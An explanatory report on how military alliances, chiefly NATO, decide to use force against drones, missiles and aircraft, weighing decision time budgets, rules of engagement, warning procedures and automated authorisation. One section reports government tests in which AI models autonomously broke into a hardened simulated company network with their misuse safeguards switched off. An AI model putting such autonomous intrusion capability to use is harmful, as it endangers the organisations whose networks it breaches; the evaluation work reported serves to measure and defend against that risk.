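# Decision speed and automation in alliance crisis response and escalation control

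## How an alliance decides to use force

A military alliance is an agreement among states to help defend one another. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) began in 1949 with twelve members and now has 32, each with its own armed forces, its own laws on using them and a government that answers to its own voters. Alliances tend to respond to a crisis in steps. They identify the threat and warn the adversary, the governments consult, and the forces respond in phases, taking stronger action only when weaker action has failed. Allies also deliberately leave vague what would trigger a larger response, which strategists call strategic ambiguity. These steps take time, and some attacks now unfold in minutes or seconds, so one proposal is to let machines carry out parts of the sequence under rules that people have written in advance. Judging that proposal requires knowing who decides what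 today, which is more complicated than an organisation chart shows.

### Fourteen minutes over Estonia

At noon on 19 May 2026 a drone crossed from Russia into south-eastern Estonia. Air surveillance crews had watched it approach. At 12:14 a Romanian F-16 on loan to NATO's patrols over the Baltic states shot it down with a single missile after the pilots had identified it by eye, according to The Aviationist's *Romanian F-16s Shoot Down Rogue Drone in Estonian Airspace* (2026). The drone was probably Ukrainian. AP's *Romanian jet shoots down what's believed to have been a Ukrainian drone* (2026) quotes Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, as saying that its likely targets were in Russia, and the Estonian military reported heavy Russian jamming of satellite navigation at the time, so nobody seems to have been attacking Estonia. *NATO planes down suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia*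 (Hallam, 2026) reports that the military's reason for shooting was to limit harm to people and infrastructure on the ground.

The usual sequence starts when a radar operator sees and reports an aircraft that transmits no identification code. Air traffic controllers call it by radio. If nobody answers, commanders may send fighters to look, and crews on permanent alert have 15 minutes to get ready, according to a NATO video on the website of the 106th Rescue Wing, an American Air National Guard unit. The order to take off comes from one of three Combined Air Operations Centres, at Torrejón in Spain, Uedem in Germany and Bodø in Norway. According to NATO, the centres together track up to 30,000 air movements a day, and the centre responsible chooses which base the fighters leave from. In May, a Latvian control centre led the intercept after takeoff.

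The official accounts disagree about why the jets were in the air. Estonia's forces said they were already flying a training sortie. *Romanian F-16 shoots down drone in Estonia during NATO air policing mission* (Marica, 2026) includes a statement from Romania's defence ministry that Uedem had scrambled them at about 11:03. If that is local time, the fighters were airborne before the drone crossed the border on either account, so the fourteen minutes do not include getting them into the air, the slowest physical part of the job. A crew that started from the ground at noon and used its full 15 minutes would not yet have taken off when the missile struck.

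It is also hard to establish who gave permission to fire. "We decided that we need to take it down," Pevkur said. The Romanian ministry said that the pilots had completed the authorisation procedures, but did not name anyone who authorised them. General Alexus Grynkewich, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), who commands NATO's military operations, said the same evening that such decisions pass down to the lowest tactical level (Antena 3, *Alexus Grynkewich, Comandantul Suprem al Forțelor Aliate din Europa*). When a French jet shot down a drone over Latvia three weeks later, Latvia's defence minister told reporters that NATO command had taken the final decision (Reuters, 2026). These statements need not conflict, because such a shot can require separate consent from the country below, the country that owns the jet and the NATO commander.

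### Who may decide what

Airspace belongs to the state below it, and a government with its own air defences may act alone. Turkey did so in 2015, when its air force shot down a Russian bomber that had spent 17 seconds in Turkish airspace (Jozwiak, 2025, *As NATO Mulls Response To Trespassing Russian Warplanes*). Estonia has no fighter jets (AFP, on SpaceWar), so its government can exercise its right to shoot only if the allied forces it hosts are willing to fire.

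Most aircraft under NATO command belong to member states, which attach national caveats, meaning restrictions on how an allied commander may use their forces. In Jozwiak's example, if NATO asks Italian jets to shoot down drones over Poland, Italy's military chief, defence minister or even prime minister must agree, depending on the arrangement. In other countries, political leaders have already given SACEUR or his subordinates the power to decide, which is called delegated authority. NATO's patrols over the Baltic states long operated with very little delegated authority. A German general at NATO's air command once told Air Force Magazine that jets on air policing duty could not engage at all unless they reverted to national command. Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission* reports that in July 2026 the allies agreed to move the authority to engage into SACEUR's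 chain of command, though members can still attach caveats.

The North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, sits above SACEUR, and all members must agree on its decisions. The Council approves the rules for a mission beforehand and discusses incidents afterwards, but it does not rule on individual drones.

The type of intruding aircraft can determine who decides whether to use force against it. In a proven hijacking, authority over the intercepting fighters passes from NATO to the country concerned, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Analysts at JAPCC, a military centre for the study of air power, describe the problem this creates with drones. If a drone behaves like a hijacked or "renegade" aircraft, the national authorities are responsible for it, and if it is clearly military, NATO can launch against it. Officers therefore have to classify the drone before they know whose authorisation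 to seek.

### Rules of engagement and self-defence

Rules of engagement are orders that set when, where and how forces may use force. NATO keeps the rules for its missions secret, so the clearest public definitions are American, from the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a manual for US military lawyers. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property that it has designated for protection. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of them. Commanders at any level may judge whether a threat is imminent, which "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous".

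Either finding permits self-defence. An American unit commander always has the right and the duty to defend the unit and other US forces nearby, whatever the restrictions on the mission. But only the president or the secretary of defense may authorise the defence of an ally. An American pilot over Estonia can therefore fire at once on an aircraft that attacks her, but she needs prior authorisation to protect an Estonian town. Once the competent authority declares a force hostile, troops may attack anyone they identify as a member of it, without having to judge that person's actions or intent. This rule is far easier to automate, because recognising a type of aircraft is simpler than judging its purpose.

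Allies differ on when soldiers may use force in self-defence. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) draws on more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and observers to compare American, British, French and German practice in Afghanistan. A French commander described a shepherd talking on his phone as a convoy left its base, clearly reporting its position. The commander would not have ordered his soldiers to shoot, but he thought many other international forces would have. European states mostly base a soldier's right to self-defence on domestic law, and fear of prosecution made many of their soldiers cautious. American forces interpreted an "imminent" threat much more loosely. The looser interpretation endangered civilians; a US Defense Department study found that mistaken perceptions of hostile intent were a leading cause of civilian casualties.

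Defenders usually have to infer an aircraft's intent from its position, course and weapons. After three Russian MiG-31 fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace on 19 September 2025, Estonian defence minister Pevkur argued that they had not flown towards the capital and that their weapons suggested no acute threat, according to Airforce Technology's *Response to airspace violation must be proportionate, says Estonian defence minister*. The European Policy Centre's *Shooting Down an Enemy Aircraft is Far from Simple Under International Law* similarly notes that an overflight by crewed fighters violates sovereignty but is not in itself an armed attack. It contrasts this with the case of Poland, which faced Russian drones that same month and could not know until impact whether they carried explosives.

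Escalation is the growth of a conflict in violence or extent, and escalation control is the effort to keep that growth within what both sides intend. One stated purpose of American rules of engagement is to avoid forcing an opponent into a "self-defense" response. Such a response can escalate a conflict even when both sides obey their rules. For example, if one side sends fighters to inspect an intruder, the intruder's commander may see hostile intent and fire, and the first side then has a hostile act to answer.

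### What the treaty requires

Two articles of NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty* govern the political side of the decision. Article 4 requires only that the members "consult together" whenever any of them believes that a member's territorial integrity, political independence or security is under threat. Under Article 5, the members treat an armed attack on any member in Europe or North America as an attack on every member. Each must then help the victim by immediately taking, alone and with the others, "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force".

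Article 5 requires each ally to take such action "as it deems necessary", so each chooses its own response. NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* states that this may or may not involve force. The duty arises when a member has suffered an armed attack and requests or accepts help. The treaty sets no procedure for invoking Article 5, and Article 4 talks need not come first. The allies judge case by case what counts as an armed attack, and the term is left vague partly on purpose. Under Article 11, members act through their own constitutional processes, which in some countries means asking parliament before sending troops abroad.

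In the late 1940s, the European negotiators wanted the United States to commit its forces automatically if one of their countries came under attack, but Washington refused. Proposing an automatic alliance response now reopens that question, at least for the larger uses of force. The treaty leaves more room for automating a narrow defensive act, such as shooting down a missile, because a state does not need Article 5 to defend its own territory.

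### Three speeds

Arguments about fast warfare often fail to distinguish between the speed of the weapon, the commander and the government. The weapon's speed here means the time between the first sign of an attack and its effect. The commander's speed is the time officers need to see the threat, judge it and give an order. The government's speed is the time ministers need to learn what has happened, consult their allies and lawyers, and agree.

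The Council takes much longer to act than an air incident may last. The MiG-31s left Estonian airspace after 12 minutes, and the Council met about them four days later. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the only time NATO has invoked Article 5, the Council met within about a day and agreed that the article would apply if the attack had come from abroad. It took until 2 October to establish that it had, which was quick for diplomacy but far too slow for air defence.

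Some weapons, and the systems that intercept them, act at machine speed, a pace set by computers and too fast for a person to review each step. Governments need not decide at that pace, because they can decide earlier. Turkey's leaders cannot have deliberated during the 17 seconds of the 2015 incursion, so they must have settled beforehand what their pilots could do. Rules of engagement let commanders quickly apply decisions that governments have reached slowly. But governments can decide in advance only about cases they imagine, and they may not have imagined a friendly drone that jamming has thrown off course.

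### Degrees of human control

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the person does nothing, an air defence battery with a human in the loop holds its fire, while one with a human on the loop shoots. Supervision also needs time. If a missile arrives in ten seconds and the officer needs twenty to understand the screen, the officer cannot decide in time whether to stop the machine.

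Automated systems also differ in what the software does. Decision support sorts information or proposes options and leaves the decision to a person. In the Estonian case, it might have flagged the drone's track and listed the nearest fighters. A fixed rule links conditions to an action. It might order a launch whenever an object crosses the border without a code, ignores the radio and heads for a town. A lawyer can read such a rule and object to it before anyone uses it. A learned model that chooses actions has no written rule to review, because its behaviour comes from training on examples or simulated battles. Its owners have to test it and hope that the tests resemble the crisis. Human control can be tight or loose with any of these types, so a learned model may only advise while a very simple rule may trigger a missile launch.

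In rule-based automated command, machines execute rules written in advance and start a response without a fresh human decision. The appeal of this arrangement depends on whether every ally that must consent to the rules can understand them. Replacing the rules with a learned model loses much of that appeal, even if the model performs better on average.

### The question in dispute

When weapons act faster than commanders can decide, or commanders act faster than governments can, an alliance can try to speed up human decisions, chiefly through decision support. In *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Ian Reynolds and Yasir Atalan are doubtful about this approach. They argue that allied systems still share data poorly, that artificial intelligence (AI) can add confusion as well as clarity, and that NATO cannot enforce common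 standards for AI. Those standards have since come under more strain. According to *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Tallinn think tank International Centre for Defence and Security, the United States increasingly puts speed first in military AI, while Europeans care more about safe and accountable use.

NATO has lately favoured delegating decisions to use force in the air. After the July agreement, Pevkur said that, once a threat is identified and the risk to bystanders cleared, "there are no longer any restrictions preventing the pilot from pressing the button", apart from national caveats. Supporters can point to Baltic Sentinel's *NATO's misguided air defense debate*, in which defence sources say that air defence battery commanders near Russia lack the autonomy to decide in time. A contributor to a Carnegie Endowment discussion (2025) adds a political reason, arguing that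 one country's decision to shoot down a Russian plane could divide the allies, so they should agree on that option beforehand for specific scenarios.

Automation takes delegation a step further by removing the officer from the decision. It is the only one of these options that still works when a weapon moves too fast for any commander to respond, which is the main argument for it. But the officer is also the last person who might notice that the situation differs from the one the rule was written for.

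The remaining position is to slow the crisis down by escorting aircraft away instead of shooting, holding some forces back, and accepting a small loss while governments find out what happened. NATO officials defended the handling of the MiG-31s this way, telling Jozwiak that the jets had posed no direct threat and that escorting them away was correct. The Czech president and the Polish prime minister were more willing to shoot. Waiting makes sense only if the alliance can absorb any attack that comes in the meantime, which depends on the weapon. Pevkur urged restraint over the Russian jets in 2025 and welcomed the looser rules for pilots in 2026. These positions are not obviously inconsistent, since a drone has no crew to kill and may be minutes from hitting a town.

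## How much time an attack leaves for a decision

An alliance can wait, or call a minister, only while the weapon is still far enough away to leave time for a response. Defenders can work out that time in advance by drawing up a time budget for each kind of attack. They compare the minutes they have with the minutes they need and look for the step that would make them late.

### The arithmetic

The time available is the distance the weapon still has to cover, divided by its speed. The time needed is the total time taken by four steps: detection (noticing the object and confirming its track), identification (working out what it is), authorisation (getting permission to fire) and interception (reaching the object and bringing it down). If the time needed is longer than the time available, the weapon reaches its target before it can be intercepted.

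In a hypothetical case, the defenders of a town 60 km inside the border first see a drone as it crosses. Detection takes them 2 minutes, identification 3, authorisation 5 and interception 6, for a total of 16 minutes, or 11 if authorisation were instant. These figures are invented, but the speeds in the table are realistic. Propeller-driven attack drones of the Shahed type, which Russia launches at Ukraine in large numbers, cruise at about 180 km/h, and jet-powered ones fly much faster.

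| Speed of the drone | Time to reach the town | If authorisation takes 5 minutes (16 in all) | If authorisation is instant (11 in all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 km/h | 20 minutes | Defenders stop it | Defenders stop it |
| 300 km/h | 12 minutes | It gets through | Defenders stop it |
| 500 km/h | about 7 minutes | It gets through | It gets through |

Automating the authorisation changes the result only for the drone at 300 km/h. It makes a difference at speeds between 225 km/h (60 km in 16 minutes) and 327 km/h (60 km in 11 minutes). People have time to decide at lower speeds, while at higher speeds the interceptor arrives too late even with automated authorisation. Against the drone at 500 km/h, for example, interception alone takes 6 of the 7 minutes. For these faster drones, the money would be better spent on interceptors closer to the town.

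Even inside that range, defenders can delegate the decision to an officer instead of automating it. If the officer decides within one minute, the total falls to 12 minutes, which is just enough to stop the drone at 300 km/h. An instant automated rule would raise the fastest speed they can stop to 327 km/h.

The steps can also overlap. A fighter pilot needs permission to shoot, but can take off and approach the target while the commander is still seeking it. If the 5 minutes of authorisation run alongside the 6 of interception, the total falls to 11 minutes, the same as a machine would have achieved, with a person still making the decision. The Romanian jets over Estonia in May 2026 had this advantage because they were in the air before the drone crossed the border. Ground-launched missiles allow less overlap because most cannot return and land after launch.

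Earlier detection can strengthen the case for automation against fast weapons while weakening it against slow ones. If radar picks up the drone 40 km before the border, it has 100 km to fly. At 300 km/h that takes 20 minutes, which leaves people ample time. At 500 km/h it takes 12, so quick authorisation, which was useless at that speed before, now decides the outcome. Defenders could also spend less time on identification, but this would cause more false alarms.

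The case for automation looks better when many drones come at once. Suppose ten cross together at 180 km/h and one officer authorises fire on each separately, taking 5 minutes per drone. Permission to shoot the first comes at minute 10, and the interceptor reaches it at minute 16. Permission for the second comes at minute 15, so its interceptor would arrive at minute 21, a minute after the drone has hit the town. Nine of the ten get through, although any of them alone would have been easy to stop. A rule executed by a machine removes this queue. An officer who can authorise fire on the whole group in one decision also removes it, provided the defenders have enough interceptors and are sure that all ten objects are hostile.

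### Ballistic missiles

A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts like a thrown stone, so school physics gives a rough flight time. At a launch angle of 45 degrees, which gives the greatest range, the flight lasts √(2R/g) seconds, where R is the distance in metres and g is the acceleration of gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. A missile would take four minutes to travel the roughly 280 km to Warsaw from Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. It would take a little over three minutes to travel the roughly 195 km from Pyongyang to Seoul, and seven and a half minutes to travel 1,000 km. Real missiles take somewhat longer because they need time to accelerate, unless the crew chooses a flatter, faster path. The formula doesn't work at intercontinental range, where the Earth's curvature matters and the usual estimate is about half an hour.

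None of the shorter flights leaves enough time for a 5-minute authorisation. But some of the other steps are also shorter, because a missile battery on alert does not have to fly out to inspect its target, and few innocent objects climb and fall like a ballistic missile. If detection and identification together take one minute and the interceptor needs another, a missile fired from Kaliningrad at Warsaw leaves about two minutes to get permission, and one fired from Pyongyang at Seoul leaves about 80 seconds. The officer commanding the battery can decide in that time if the government has delegated the authority, but nobody can count on reaching a minister that quickly. In a salvo, decisions queue up again, and the officer has to authorise fire on everything that meets a description, which is close to applying a rule.

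### The Estonian incursion of September 2025

The three Russian MiG-31s stayed in Estonian airspace for 12 minutes. On the example budget, getting permission to fire and moving an interceptor into position would have taken 16 minutes, so the jets would have left first. With instant authorisation, the defenders could have fired at minute 11, but that alone does not show that Estonia needed faster authorisation.

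The aircraft stayed for twelve minutes, however, which nobody knew until they had gone. A defender needs to know how soon an aircraft could attack. At 900 km/h, an ordinary cruising speed for a jet, a fighter covers 60 km in four minutes and about 180 km in twelve. If the MiGs had turned towards a target 60 km away, even the 11-minute budget would have been far too long. Because they did not turn, NATO officials and Estonia's defence minister both thought it right not to shoot. Automated authorisation by minute 11 would have hastened a shot that the people in charge did not want.

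The incursion led to faster procedures. Foreign minister Margus Tsahkna said Estonia had been working since then towards the air defence mission that the allies agreed on at their July 2026 summit, according to ERR News' *NATO's Baltic Air Policing mission upgrades to air defense mission* (2026). Pevkur said he could not give details of the new powers, so outsiders cannot tell how many minutes they save.

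Part of the plan would save time on a different step, interception. DroneXL (2026), citing Politico, reported before the summit that the proposal would let SACEUR move air defences around the alliance and set their alert levels without formal approval from each member government. A battery that is already on alert near the threatened town needs fewer minutes to engage. SACEUR could make these decisions days before any drone appears, without automation.

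### How fast adversaries decide

Advocates of automation often assume that adversaries act at machine speed. NATO Allied Command Transformation, the alliance's headquarters for developing new capabilities, also describes an "era of machine-speed warfare" in which threats evolve in seconds.

A missile four minutes from Warsaw leaves the defender four minutes to decide, whether a computer launched it or a colonel did after a month of planning. The attacker picks the moment and can deliberate as long as it likes beforehand, so a fast weapon is not evidence that the attacker decided quickly. The attacker's use of automation leaves the defender less time only when it lets a few people launch and steer far more weapons at once, or when the weapons change course or target in response to the defence faster than people can follow.

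In August 2026 Major Ben Schiff, a US Army software officer working on NATO's eastern flank, told the German newspaper Bild that both Russia and Ukraine still rely on people to control their drones. Some drones can fly themselves for short periods, but operators do most of the piloting, according to the account by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV. In the same account, Wild Hornets, which makes Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone, says it expects AI to enter almost every stage of a flight, including finding a target and the final approach. But even in drone warfare, where machine speed should matter most, the company wants people to keep choosing what to hit, because Russia constantly changes its tactics and operators have to adjust.

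Schiff's remark is limited as evidence because it concerns who flies drones at the front and reveals little about how Russian headquarters plan strikes. A long-range drone following a route programmed the night before also needs no pilot, though it makes no decisions. Schiff expects the pressure from the number of drones to grow. People would still decide what each drone does, but he wants to automate what he calls the most boring parts of a flight, the search over the battlefield, because "we don't have a million pilots", as TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders* quotes him.

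Much less is publicly known about automation in Russian and Chinese command posts. China's armed forces say they are aiming for "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps to sense, plan and command, but that is weak evidence of what officers currently let the software do. For Russia, the nearest thing to evidence on speed concerns politics rather than automation. A NATO planner quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026) thinks that the war of attrition in Ukraine is Russia's fallback. Against NATO, he expects Russia to try to seize part of the eastern flank quickly, "act before the Alliance can make decisions collectively", and then use nuclear threats to keep what it has taken.

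Such an operation would have to move faster than the North Atlantic Council, which met four days after the MiG incursion. Russian generals could do that without AI, in hours or days. Giving machines permission to shoot down drones would not help much, because the allies would still lack an agreement to send troops. If the planner is right, the most dangerous Russian plan exploits the time governments take to decide, while most proposals for automation would speed up commanders' decisions.

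### Cyber attack

In a cyberattack, the attacker's decisions can be made at computer speed, and the evidence that machines can make them has become much stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published its latest results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute had built to be hard. Unlike earlier tests, it contained no weakness planted for the attacker to find, and the models found their way in without human help.

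The test network belonged to a fictional company that did sensitive research and kept its corporate, management and research systems separate. The AI models started on a machine that could reach the network, but they had no login details. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they had to recover the scrambled password of the administrator who controlled the research computers, without being told how. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, with a technical fault ending its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had expected the network to withstand every model released in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

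Several conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The computers ran automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, was there to respond. One standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. For these reasons, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

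Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports fast progress up to a limit. In the security company's tests against real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

In the AISI network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours. Single steps can be much faster. Digital Today reports that in an AISI test in April 2026, an earlier model, GPT-5.5, took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to work out how a program functioned, a task that might take a human expert about 12 hours. But a whole break-in requires many such steps, with failed attempts in between. An alert security team facing GPT-6.2 Astra would have had most of a day in the median run, ample time to consult a lawyer and perhaps an ally.

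In a cyber attack, the time for a decision starts only when defenders notice something wrong, and they may notice nothing until the damage begins. In that case late detection causes the delay, and faster permission to strike back doesn't help. An intruder who already controls a network can also wait for months and then shut it down in seconds. Haigh's advice to British organisations is consistent with this because it focuses on removing openings early. Haigh recommends fixing known flaws within hours instead of days, watching continuously for intruders, and preparing to isolate and restore systems. A company or ministry can automate the isolation of its own infected computers without asking any ally.

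Cost may matter more to an alliance than speed. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so an attacker who could reproduce it could try a thousand networks for about $168,000. The NCSC expects models whose weights anyone can download, and whose safeguards users can therefore remove, to reach a comparable level during 2027. Progress has been quick. In April 2026, AISI reported, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's earlier and weaker network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In February the institute had estimated that the length of cyber task models could complete on their own was doubling every 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its November estimate, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

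Real incidents are harder to interpret. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that British prime minister Andy Burnham called a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions "AI-enabled", and that some of the department's services were still offline a week later. That description does not show how fast the attack moved or how much of it a person directed. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may come from victims who have learned to look for AI. If even part of the rise is real, allied governments will face the cyber version of the ten drones, with many moderately fast attacks requiring the same few experts at once.

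### NATO's plan to halve the delay

So far, NATO has responded to short decision times mainly by helping people decide faster. Its Next Generation Targeting project connects national computer systems and uses AI to sort the information they collect. The project aims to cut the time from information to decision by more than 50 percent, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Next Generation Targeting Helps NATO Move Faster from Information to Decision* (2026). Its stated principle is that technology should support commanders and not replace them.

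In the example budget, detection, identification and authorisation take 10 minutes together. Halving that time would save 5 minutes, as much as making authorisation instant. The defenders could then stop the drone flying at 300 km/h with a person still making the decision, but they would still miss the one flying at 500 km/h. It is hard to judge whether NATO's real delay would shrink in the same way, because the command gives a percentage but not the number of minutes it starts from. Software that finds and ranks targets faster also may not shorten the time it takes to reach an Italian minister by telephone.

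The project is still in trials. *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting* (IBTimes UK) reports that NATO tested it in Latvia on 29 and 30 October 2026, at an event that drew more than 30 countries and 100 companies, and that officials described the work as experimentation, not procurement. Basic connections between allies are also new. *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that a British brigadier said in May that NATO hoped to hold its first test of passing targeting data from one country's sensors to another's weapons by the end of the year. The data would travel over the network of the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative, whose first counter-drone capability is due in 2027, according to *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year* (Adamowski, 2026).

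The plans also involve more automation than the phrase "support commanders" suggests. NATO Allied Command Transformation intends to feed rules of engagement and legal thresholds into an automated targeting system. The system would reduce 10,000 potential targets to 1,000 priority engagements, while human judgement remains "the ultimate authority". If ten officers divided those 1,000 engagements equally over an hour, they would have 36 seconds for each one to check the target, the law and the risk to bystanders before approving a strike.

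## Identifying and warning an intruder before firing

Warnings take up part of the time before a shot. In peacetime, armed forces seldom start with aimed fire. They call to the intruder first, then take steps that are increasingly hard to overlook.

| Step | Aircraft | Ship | Person on foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | Radio, on the emergency frequency | Radio or loudspeaker | Loudspeaker |
| Visual signal | A fighter flies alongside and rocks its wings | Lamps, flags or manoeuvres nearby | Soldiers show themselves |
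| Blocking | The fighter crosses the intruder's path | A ship puts its hull in the way | Soldiers bar the way |
| Warning shot | Cannon fire or flares where the crew can see them | Shots into the water | Shots that miss on purpose |
| Aimed fire | Missile or cannon | Guns or missiles | Rifles or machine guns |

Forces skip steps when they are under attack, and some steps work better in one setting than in another. For example, a ship can block another ship for an hour, but a fighter can barely block an airliner.

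### What a warning achieves

A warning gives a lost pilot who hears it the chance to turn back. It also strengthens the legal case for force, which a state may use in self-defence only when milder measures would not be enough. Finally, it can produce evidence of intent, because a crew that understands an order to leave and keeps coming is doing so deliberately.

An aircraft's silence after a radio call is stronger evidence of hostility when innocent crews are likely to have heard the call. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 unidentified aircraft approach a border, and 100 of them are hostile. If 95 hostile crews and 45 innocent ones do not answer the call, 140 aircraft stay silent and 68% of those are hostile. If 450 innocent crews do not answer because they never hear it, 545 aircraft stay silent and only 17% are hostile. An officer who does not know whether the call got through cannot tell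 which situation he is in.

Soviet air defence made this mistake with Korean Air Lines flight 007. On 1 September 1983 the Boeing 747, bound from Anchorage to Seoul, strayed hundreds of kilometres off course and crossed Soviet territory, probably because the crew had left the autopilot holding a fixed compass heading. A Soviet fighter pilot, Gennadi Osipovich, flashed his lights and fired more than 200 cannon rounds past the airliner. He was behind it, where the crew had little chance of seeing him, and his armour-piercing rounds had no tracer to make them visible in the dark. Nobody on the Soviet side called the airliner on the emergency frequency. At about that time it climbed, with permission from Tokyo, and lost speed, which the Soviets took for an evasive manoeuvre. Osipovich then shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. The cockpit recording, which Russia released a decade later,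 contains no sign that the crew knew a fighter was there.

To those on the ground, the intruder seemed to have ignored warnings by lights and gunfire and then tried to escape. Visual identification did not help either. Osipovich said years later that he had seen two rows of windows and known that the aircraft was a civilian type, but had thought it could be in military use. The year after the incident, the member states of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopted an amendment to its founding treaty that requires them to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, while preserving the right of self-defence.

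### How South Korea shortened its warnings

Warnings can also endanger the people who give them. South Korea's navy patrols the Northern Limit Line in the Yellow Sea, a boundary the United Nations Command drew after the Korean War and North Korea has never recognised. Its crews used to follow five steps (StrategyPage, 2002): a radio warning, threatening manoeuvres, blocking manoeuvres, a warning shot and fire on the target. Blocking brings a patrol boat close to the intruder's guns. On 29 June 2002 a North Korean boat opened fire at short range near Yeonpyeong island, and six South Korean sailors died.

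South Korea changed the rules within weeks. The usual account is that five steps became three: a show of force, warning shots and aimed fire. StrategyPage reported in July 2002 that the navy had dropped the first three steps, which would leave two, and that ships could fire warning shots from 900 metres. Both accounts and the encyclopedia article *Battle of Yeonpyeong (2002)* agree that the navy dropped the blocking step.

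The navy's rules for artillery changed later. In August 2010 North Korea fired nearly 120 shells towards the line, and some landed on the southern side. The South sent warnings by naval hotline and held its fire, because its rules allowed it to return fire only if more shots followed. It then decided to copy the rules for the land border, where troops return fire immediately, according to The Korea Times (2010).

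The sequence got longer again in 2018, when the two Koreas agreed to two warning broadcasts and two rounds of warning fire before any military action, according to the South Korean Ministry of National Defense's *2018 Defense White Paper* (2018). The aim was to prevent accidental clashes. North Korea renounced the agreement in 2023, and South Korea suspended it in 2024. The weapons did not require either the short sequence or the long one. South Korea shortened its warnings after a surprise attack and lengthened them when both governments were more worried about accidents.

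South Korean troops on the land border now broadcast a warning when North Korean soldiers approach the demarcation line, and they fire warning shots if the soldiers cross it, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean military fires warning shots* (2026), which cites the South Korean agency Yonhap. In August 2026 several soldiers crossed in the east and returned after the warning shots. Khaleej Times' *South Korea fires warning shots after North Korean soldiers crossed demarcation line* (2026) carries a Yonhap report that they were probably on patrol and that North Korean troops had crossed 17 times the year before. Because crossings were frequent and showed little apparent intent to attack, a rule of shooting at soldiers without first firing warning shots would have killed people needlessly.

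Warning shots at sea can work too, if there is time. Army Recognition's *Republic of Korea Navy Fired Warning Shots at North Korean Patrol Boat* reports that in 2016 a North Korean patrol boat crossed the sea boundary just before 7 a.m. and left at 7.15, after the South Korean navy fired five warning shots. But where the boundary is in dispute, the other side may see the warning as a provocation. Baird Maritime's *North and South Korea exchange warning shots along Yellow Sea maritime border* reports that one night in October 2022, a South Korean ship called to a North Korean merchant vessel and fired warning shots, and North Korea fired warning shots of its own.

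### When the intruder is a drone

A drone that follows a programmed route will not respond to a call or to cannon fire across its nose. If all 1,000 intruders in the earlier example were drones of this kind, none would answer, and the share of hostile ones among the silent would still be 10%, so the call would not help the defenders identify them. For every minute the defenders waited, a jet-powered drone flying at 500 km/h would cover more than 8 km.

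Some drones have an operator who could turn them back, but the defenders would need to identify and reach the operator in time, and jamming may already have cut the operator's link to the drone. For a stray Ukrainian drone, a call to Kyiv is probably the closest equivalent to a radio warning.

A warning can still help people near the drone's path. On 17 September 2026, as Russia attacked western Ukraine, residents of several Polish border districts received an alert about a possible air attack, according to Portal Obronny's *Wiceszef MON ujawnia*. The day before, Poland had briefly halted operations at the airports in Lublin and Rzeszów. Closing airspace protects passengers and leaves fewer harmless aircraft that a radar operator could mistake for a drone.

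The legal case for firing also changes when nobody is on board. With no crew to protect, a state has little reason to go through the warning steps. It must instead justify its belief that nobody was on board and its decision to risk dropping debris on people below. Both depend on identification, which therefore has to provide most of the justification that the warning did.

### Poland's new rules

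Within two weeks in September 2026, Poland changed both how it authorises fire on intruders and how it identifies them. On 17 September, as a fast object approached from Ukraine, the operational commander, General Ireneusz Nowak, ordered F-16 pilots to shoot it down if it crossed the border. It struck 4 km short of the border, according to Großwald's *Poland Issues Pre-Authorised Shoot-Down Order for Jet Drone at Border* (2026). An object flying at 500 km/h covers that distance in about half a minute.

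Deputy defence minister Cezary Tomczyk said that the pilots did not have to check with Nowak again before firing. He used the word "automatically", but a person had made the decision about a raid already under way, and another person would have carried it out. The order saved the time needed for a radio conversation, but pilots still had to identify the target. Tomczyk called this absolutely necessary in peacetime, because a pilot might otherwise shoot down a light civilian aircraft.

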